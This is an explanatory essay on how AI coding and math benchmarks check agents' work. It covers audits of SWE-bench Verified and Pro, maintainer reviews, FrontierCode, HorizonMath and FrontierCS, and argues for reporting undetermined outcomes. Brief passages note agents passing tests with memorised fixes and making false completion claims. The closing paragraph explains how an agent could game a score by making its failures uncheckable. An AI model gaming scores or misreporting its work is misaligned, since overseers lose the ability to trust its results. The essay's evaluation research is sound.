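SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 issues, such as bug reports, from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of an issue and the code as it was before the fix, and must write a change that resolves the issue. A program then runs two sets of hidden tests: those that failed before the original fix and should now pass, and those that passed all along and should still pass. Running these tests takes little compute, but developers wrote them to check one particular fix, not to judge other people's solutions.

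In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests checked for details that the task didn't require. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the task didn't describe. One description mentions a single bug in a mathematical function, while the tests cover three.

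The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The rate among the other 362 problems is probably lower, because the audit concentrated on problems that a model kept failing. But even if all 362 were sound, the overall rate would still be 16%, well above the 5–10% that the research organization Epoch AI had estimated.

A model trained on the original fix can pass a flawed test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning referred to the release notes of a later version of the software. That version introduced a parameter that the tests needed but the task description left out. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the description for some tasks. A flawed test can therefore accept a memorized solution from one model after rejecting another model's good solution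 to the same task.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher put the figure at 27.4%, and human engineers put it at 34.1%. Yet frontier models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so a model that passed 80.3% must have passed broken tasks equal to at least 7.7% of the total. The model may have passed some of these from memory. Other passes may be false acceptances, because some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete solution passes.

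### What a maintainer would merge

The evaluation organization METR asked four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes to merge into a project, to review 296 changes written by five models. The maintainers came from three SWE-bench projects and didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. The share they would merge was about 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests (METR, 2026).

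This figure already allows for inconsistency among the maintainers. METR also had them review changes that people had written and the projects had merged years earlier, and they accepted only 68%. If those changes were right, the maintainers wrongly rejected 32% of them, so METR divided the models' merge rates by 0.68. Without that correction, the gap would be 35 points. The 68% comes from only 47 changes, so the true rate could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's margin of error leaves out this uncertainty, but the gap is clear throughout that range.

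Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written. A user who only wants working code would count only the first kind as false acceptances by the tests, while a maintainer would count both. A test suite's error rate therefore depends on the specification, even when the tests and results stay the same. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer could respond to the review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

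METR found little sign of the problem OpenAI reported. When maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests, they found a valid one for only 1 of 27 issues. The two results are compatible because METR asked whether a particular failed change was good enough to merge, while OpenAI asked whether the tests would reject *some* correct change, and looked only at problems that a model often failed. With only 27 issues, the true rate in METR's study could also be as high as 19%.

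Tests may be even less informative for large changes. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of a small set of tasks, but METR's staff considered none of the changes they reviewed ready to merge. The human solutions to those tasks averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. An agent writing a longer change has more chances to make mistakes that the tests don't cover.

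FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, collects the maintainers' judgement in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that maintainers spent more than 40 hours per task writing down what they would require of a change. That is over 6,000 hours for the 150 tasks in the first version, but Cognition can then grade any number of agents without asking a maintainer again. Some requirements are *blockers*, and a change that violates any of them scores zero. Programs check many of the requirements, and a language model judges others, such as readability.

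Several parts of this design address known weaknesses of tests. A language model can adapt the hidden tests to the names an agent has chosen, which would solve the `get_annotation` problem. The agent's own tests must fail on the original code, because otherwise they don't detect the bug. Each task's author also tried to pass with a deliberately incomplete solution, and to write a valid solution that the criteria would wrongly reject.

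The criteria still reflect one maintainer's preferences. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote code that prints exactly the right warnings, but a blocker rejects it because it assumes two output streams are always the same. Another maintainer might well have accepted it. It's also unclear how many errors remain. Lu and colleagues report an 81% reduction compared with other benchmarks, but they describe it once as fewer false acceptances and once as fewer errors of both kinds.

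Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Some blockers cover things a careful developer would infer without being told, such as fixing the same bug in neighbouring code. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0, while Grok 4.7 fell from 47.6% to 28.6%, so the gap between the two models grew from 7 points to 17. In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%.

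These scores are averages of weighted points, not merge rates, and a change that clears every blocker can still lose points for style. Since no change can earn more than 100%, the share of changes that clear every blocker is at least as high as the score.

Cognition's work also shows that a merged change isn't necessarily correct. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Reviewers often found subtle cases that the original developers had missed, and in one project an agent found a security vulnerability.

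### Comparison with a professional

Many paid jobs have neither tests nor a maintainer. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives agents real freelance projects that a professional has already completed. The score is the share of projects for which people judge the agent's result to be at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at the time. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

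This method spares people from writing down everything that makes a result good, because the professional's work serves as the standard. However, people have to examine the results of each new agent, whereas FrontierCode's maintainers do most of their work once.

To interpret 41.3%, one would need to know how a second, equally skilled professional would score on the same projects under the same judges, much as METR needed its 68%. A score of 100% would be the wrong standard for human performance. If the judges never declared a tie, they would prefer the second professional's result about half the time, for a score of about 50%. If they called half of the comparisons a tie, the score would be about 75%.

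The judges can also miss a hidden defect in one or both results. If a freelancer and an agent each build a delivery-cost spreadsheet for the courier company, the spreadsheets may look equally good even though one has a wrong formula for parcels over 20 kg. A comparison works best for qualities the judges can see in the time they have.

### Problems whose solutions are easy to recognize

Instead of looking for a check that suits the goal, benchmark makers can look for goals that suit a check. HorizonMath consists of 113 mathematical problems, most of them unsolved, that a program can grade. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, use three kinds of check:

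- Some problems ask for an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can calculate only as a decimal. The program compares the formula's value with the known digits, usually to 20 places.
- Others ask for a construction that beats the best published one, such as a denser packing. The program confirms that the construction is valid and measures it.
- The rest ask for an object that nobody has found. The program tests every property the object must have.

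The second and third checks can fully confirm success, but the first can't, because a formula can match a number to 20 digits without being exact. A match by coincidence is very unlikely, but an agent could calculate the number to 20 digits and submit it as a fraction. The rules forbid such answers, and a language model is used to check for violations. Most of the benchmark's problems ask for formulas, so much of its automatic verification relies partly on a model judge.

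Most of the leading models that Wang and colleagues tested scored below 10%. GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each produced three results that solved an open problem or improved on the best published result. The failures are hard to interpret because nobody knows how many of the problems have a solution. A given number may have no formula of the permitted kind, and a published packing may already be the best possible. An agent that proved either of these would settle the question but get no credit, because the program accepts only formulas and constructions. HorizonMath therefore leaves out claims such as "no shorter route exists".

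### Scores without a known optimum

Mang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *FrontierCS*, give partial credit instead. Their 156 computing problems have no known best solution, but a program can check that a solution is valid and measure its quality. In one problem, the agent has to fill a bag with the most valuable items without exceeding limits on mass and volume. If the items are worth $v$, the score is

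$$100 \times \frac{v - v_{\text{base}}}{v_{\text{ref}} - v_{\text{base}}},$$

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 100. Here $v_{\text{base}}$ is the value that a simple method achieves, and $v_{\text{ref}}$ is the value of an expert's solution.

This score measures how close the agent comes to the expert, which may differ greatly from how close it comes to the optimum. If the best possible bag is worth 1,000, the expert's 800 and the simple method's 600, a bag worth 790 scores 95. A bag worth 1,000 scores 100, the same as the expert's. In another problem, packing squares into a larger square, the expert's packing scores 95 to leave room for improvement. But for some numbers of squares, mathematicians have proved the best known packing optimal, so a perfect answer scores only 95. An overseer who wants to know how much improvement is possible still needs a proved limit, as with the optimality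 gap.

A second version, *FrontierCS 2*, compares agents with published research. Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) took the code that accompanied a paper, deleted the part that contained the paper's contribution, and asked agents to write something better. An agent passes only if it beats the original on every measure and every hidden workload. One video-generation task, for example, requires the agent's code to take at most 96% of the original's time while keeping three measures of image quality within narrow limits.

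The agent has five hours and can submit any number of attempts. It gets a score on a set of development workloads, but the final workloads and the original code stay on a separate system that it can't reach. It also has to choose which attempt counts, so the test partly measures whether it can recognize its best work.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 58% of the 48 tasks. On 16 of the tasks, all 12 agents failed. Most attempts that scored higher overall than the original still fell short on at least one measure, and checking only the overall score would have counted them as successes. Each agent attempted each task once, so the margin of error on the 58% is about 14 points.

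Even this strict check can't show whether an agent has met a goal such as "find a new method", which researchers care about. In a task on private database lookups, Muse Wonder 1.0 found a clever way to shorten the server's replies using two checksums, but GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly higher with a much smaller saving. Mang, Zheng and colleagues discovered the checksum idea only by reading the code.

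### When the outcome is years away

In *Apodex Discovery*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) started from valuable problems in industry and science. They surveyed 561 industries, collected 423 problems and selected 20 for the first release. Nobody has to know the answer to a problem in advance, but the problem must have a criterion for recognizing or refuting a solution.

Sometimes the outcome that matters takes years to observe, so the benchmark uses a substitute. One problem concerns the design of virus shells, and its ultimate goal is a treatment that helps patients. The benchmark instead compares an agent's work with laboratory measurements that the agent hasn't seen. An agent can score very well on this comparison without bringing a treatment any closer.

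Wang, Feng and colleagues also grade how the agent worked. A process verifier reads the record of the agent's actions and scores six things, including whether the agent supported its claims with evidence and corrected its errors. The verifier isn't given the outcome or the agent's identity. This grade is available immediately, but how carefully an agent works doesn't determine whether its answer is right. The grade would be a sensible way to decide which results experts should examine first, but not a substitute for checking the outcome.

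### Waiting for experts

Some benchmarks accept answers that only a person can judge. First Proof has ten questions from its authors' unpublished research, each answered with a proof. The authors have solved the questions, but a correct proof may take a different approach from theirs, so somebody still has to read every submission. With only ten questions, each verdict changes an agent's score by 10 points. A model reviewer such as OSVerify can reduce the amount people have to read.

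UQ ("Unsolved Questions") uses unanswered questions from forums such as Stack Exchange. Mang, Chai and colleagues give a pass rate of only around 15% for the top models. The questions reflect what people wanted to know, but the benchmark has no reference answers, so it depends on volunteers who know the subject. HorizonMath questions whether UQ measures progress reliably, because some questions are ambiguous, its verifiers are brittle and it needs the community's help. A question may also have gone unanswered because it is badly worded rather than hard.

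Expert verdicts can change. Annotators had approved the proof about cutting up a rectangle before Nie and colleagues found a counterexample, and METR's maintainers turned down a third of the changes that their projects had merged. A score that depends on expert review should therefore come with a date and a list of the individual verdicts, so that others can correct it.

### The goals that get left out

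A benchmark score applies only to the kinds of goal that the benchmark's makers could feasibly check. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), for example, left out problems that were too hard to check when they built *VeriContest*, a benchmark of 1,006 programming problems. The hardest version of the task is to write a specification, a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. The verification tool Verus checks the proof, but it supports only part of Rust, so they excluded problems that need decimal arithmetic or certain common data structures. For most of the benchmark, they also discarded any problem that an agent couldn't verify within 20 minutes, or within another 20 minutes with an expert's help.

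The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 97.5% of the problems when it only had to write the program, and 6.8% when it had to produce all three parts. The 6.8% is probably too high for programming problems in general, because the discarded problems were harder to verify.

Task selection can also make agents look worse. FrontierCS reviewers kept a problem only if the expert's solution was much better than the best model's, and Merlin-Bench kept only cases that at least one weaker model failed. Low scores on a new benchmark therefore partly result from how its makers chose the tasks.

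The distortion gets worse when developers train models on goals that are easy to check. Reinforcement learning requires a reward for each attempt, which a program can supply for much of coding and mathematics but not for choosing a research direction. Agents are therefore likely to improve fastest on the goals that are easiest to benchmark.

METR has also tested models on tasks that require judgement, and included the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers found useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This fits the models' poor results on TASTE's research proposals.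 Success at coding therefore doesn't automatically carry over to work that depends on judgement, though two tasks are too few to show how large the difference is across all such work.

A benchmark may reveal little about an agent's performance on a whole job. Suppose only 20% of the courier company's goals are quick to check, and an agent meets 80% of those, or 16% of all the goals. Its overall success rate could be anywhere from 16%, if it fails at everything else, to 96%, if it succeeds at everything else. Testing more of the quick-to-check goals would make the 80% figure more precise but would hardly narrow this range.

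### Reporting three outcomes

Most benchmarks count each result as a success or a failure, even if nobody has been able to tell which it is. A more informative report has three outcomes: met, not met and undetermined. Suppose that out of 100 results, experts have confirmed 40, refuted 35 and left 25 undetermined. If all 25 are wrong, the success rate is 40%. If all 25 are right, it is 65%. In general, with $M$ results confirmed and $U$ undetermined out of $N$, the success rate on these tasks lies between

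$$\frac{M}{N} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{M+U}{N}.$$

These limits assume that every confirmed result is right and every refuted result is wrong. They also apply only to these 100 tasks. An estimate for similar tasks has a further margin of error, which shrinks as the number of tasks grows. The uncertainty from undetermined results shrinks only if someone determines whether those results are right.

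What belongs in each column depends on the check:

| Type of goal | Met | Not met | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug (SWE-bench Verified) | A reviewer confirms the fix | The bug is still there | The change fails a flawed test |
| Find an exact formula (HorizonMath) | Somebody proves the formula | The digits don't match | The digits match, but there is no proof |
| Find an unknown object (HorizonMath) | The object has every required property | A proof shows that no such object exists | The agent finds nothing |
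| Prove a theorem (First Proof) | Experts accept the proof | Experts find a serious error | Experts are still reading, or disagree |

An agent's own completion claim doesn't belong in the "met" column, since such claims are often false.

At the time of OpenAI's audit, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%. The flawed tests OpenAI found could explain failures on up to 16.4% of the tasks, so the true success rate could be as high as 97.3%. It could also be lower than 80.9%, because METR's maintainers rejected many of the changes that passed the tests.

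In a smaller example from FrontierCS 2, the company behind Gemini 4 Argon refused to complete two of the model's 48 runs, and Mang, Zheng and colleagues counted both as failures. That is right for a user who needs the job done, but the two runs don't show whether the model could have succeeded. Treating them as undetermined raises the upper limit of its score by about 4 points.

People often leave out the undetermined results. In the example with 100 results, this gives 40 out of 75, or 53%, which is correct only if the undetermined results are right as often as the others. That is unlikely if they are undetermined because they are long or complicated. Leaving them out can also change a ranking. Suppose a second agent has 50 confirmed results, 45 refuted and 5 undetermined, so its success rate is between 50% and 55%. If undetermined results are left out, the first agent is slightly ahead,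 with 53.3% to 52.6%. If they count as failures, the second agent leads by 10 points, so the evidence doesn't show which agent is better.

Experts can narrow the range by checking a random sample of the undetermined results. If they check 10 of the first agent's 25 and find 2 right and 8 wrong, the range shrinks from 40–65% to 42–57%. Because the sample was random, it also suggests that about 20% of the 25 are right, which would make the overall rate about 45%, though a sample of 10 is too small for a precise estimate.

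The choice of score also matters if developers train agents on it. If undetermined results don't count, an agent can improve its score by making its failures impossible to check. In the first example, an agent that made all 35 of its refuted results undetermined would score 40 out of 40. If developers reward only confirmed successes, the agent gains nothing by doing this, but it does gain by providing a certificate or other evidence that turns an undetermined success into a confirmed one. But agents then also have a reason to avoid valuable goals that nobody can check yet.
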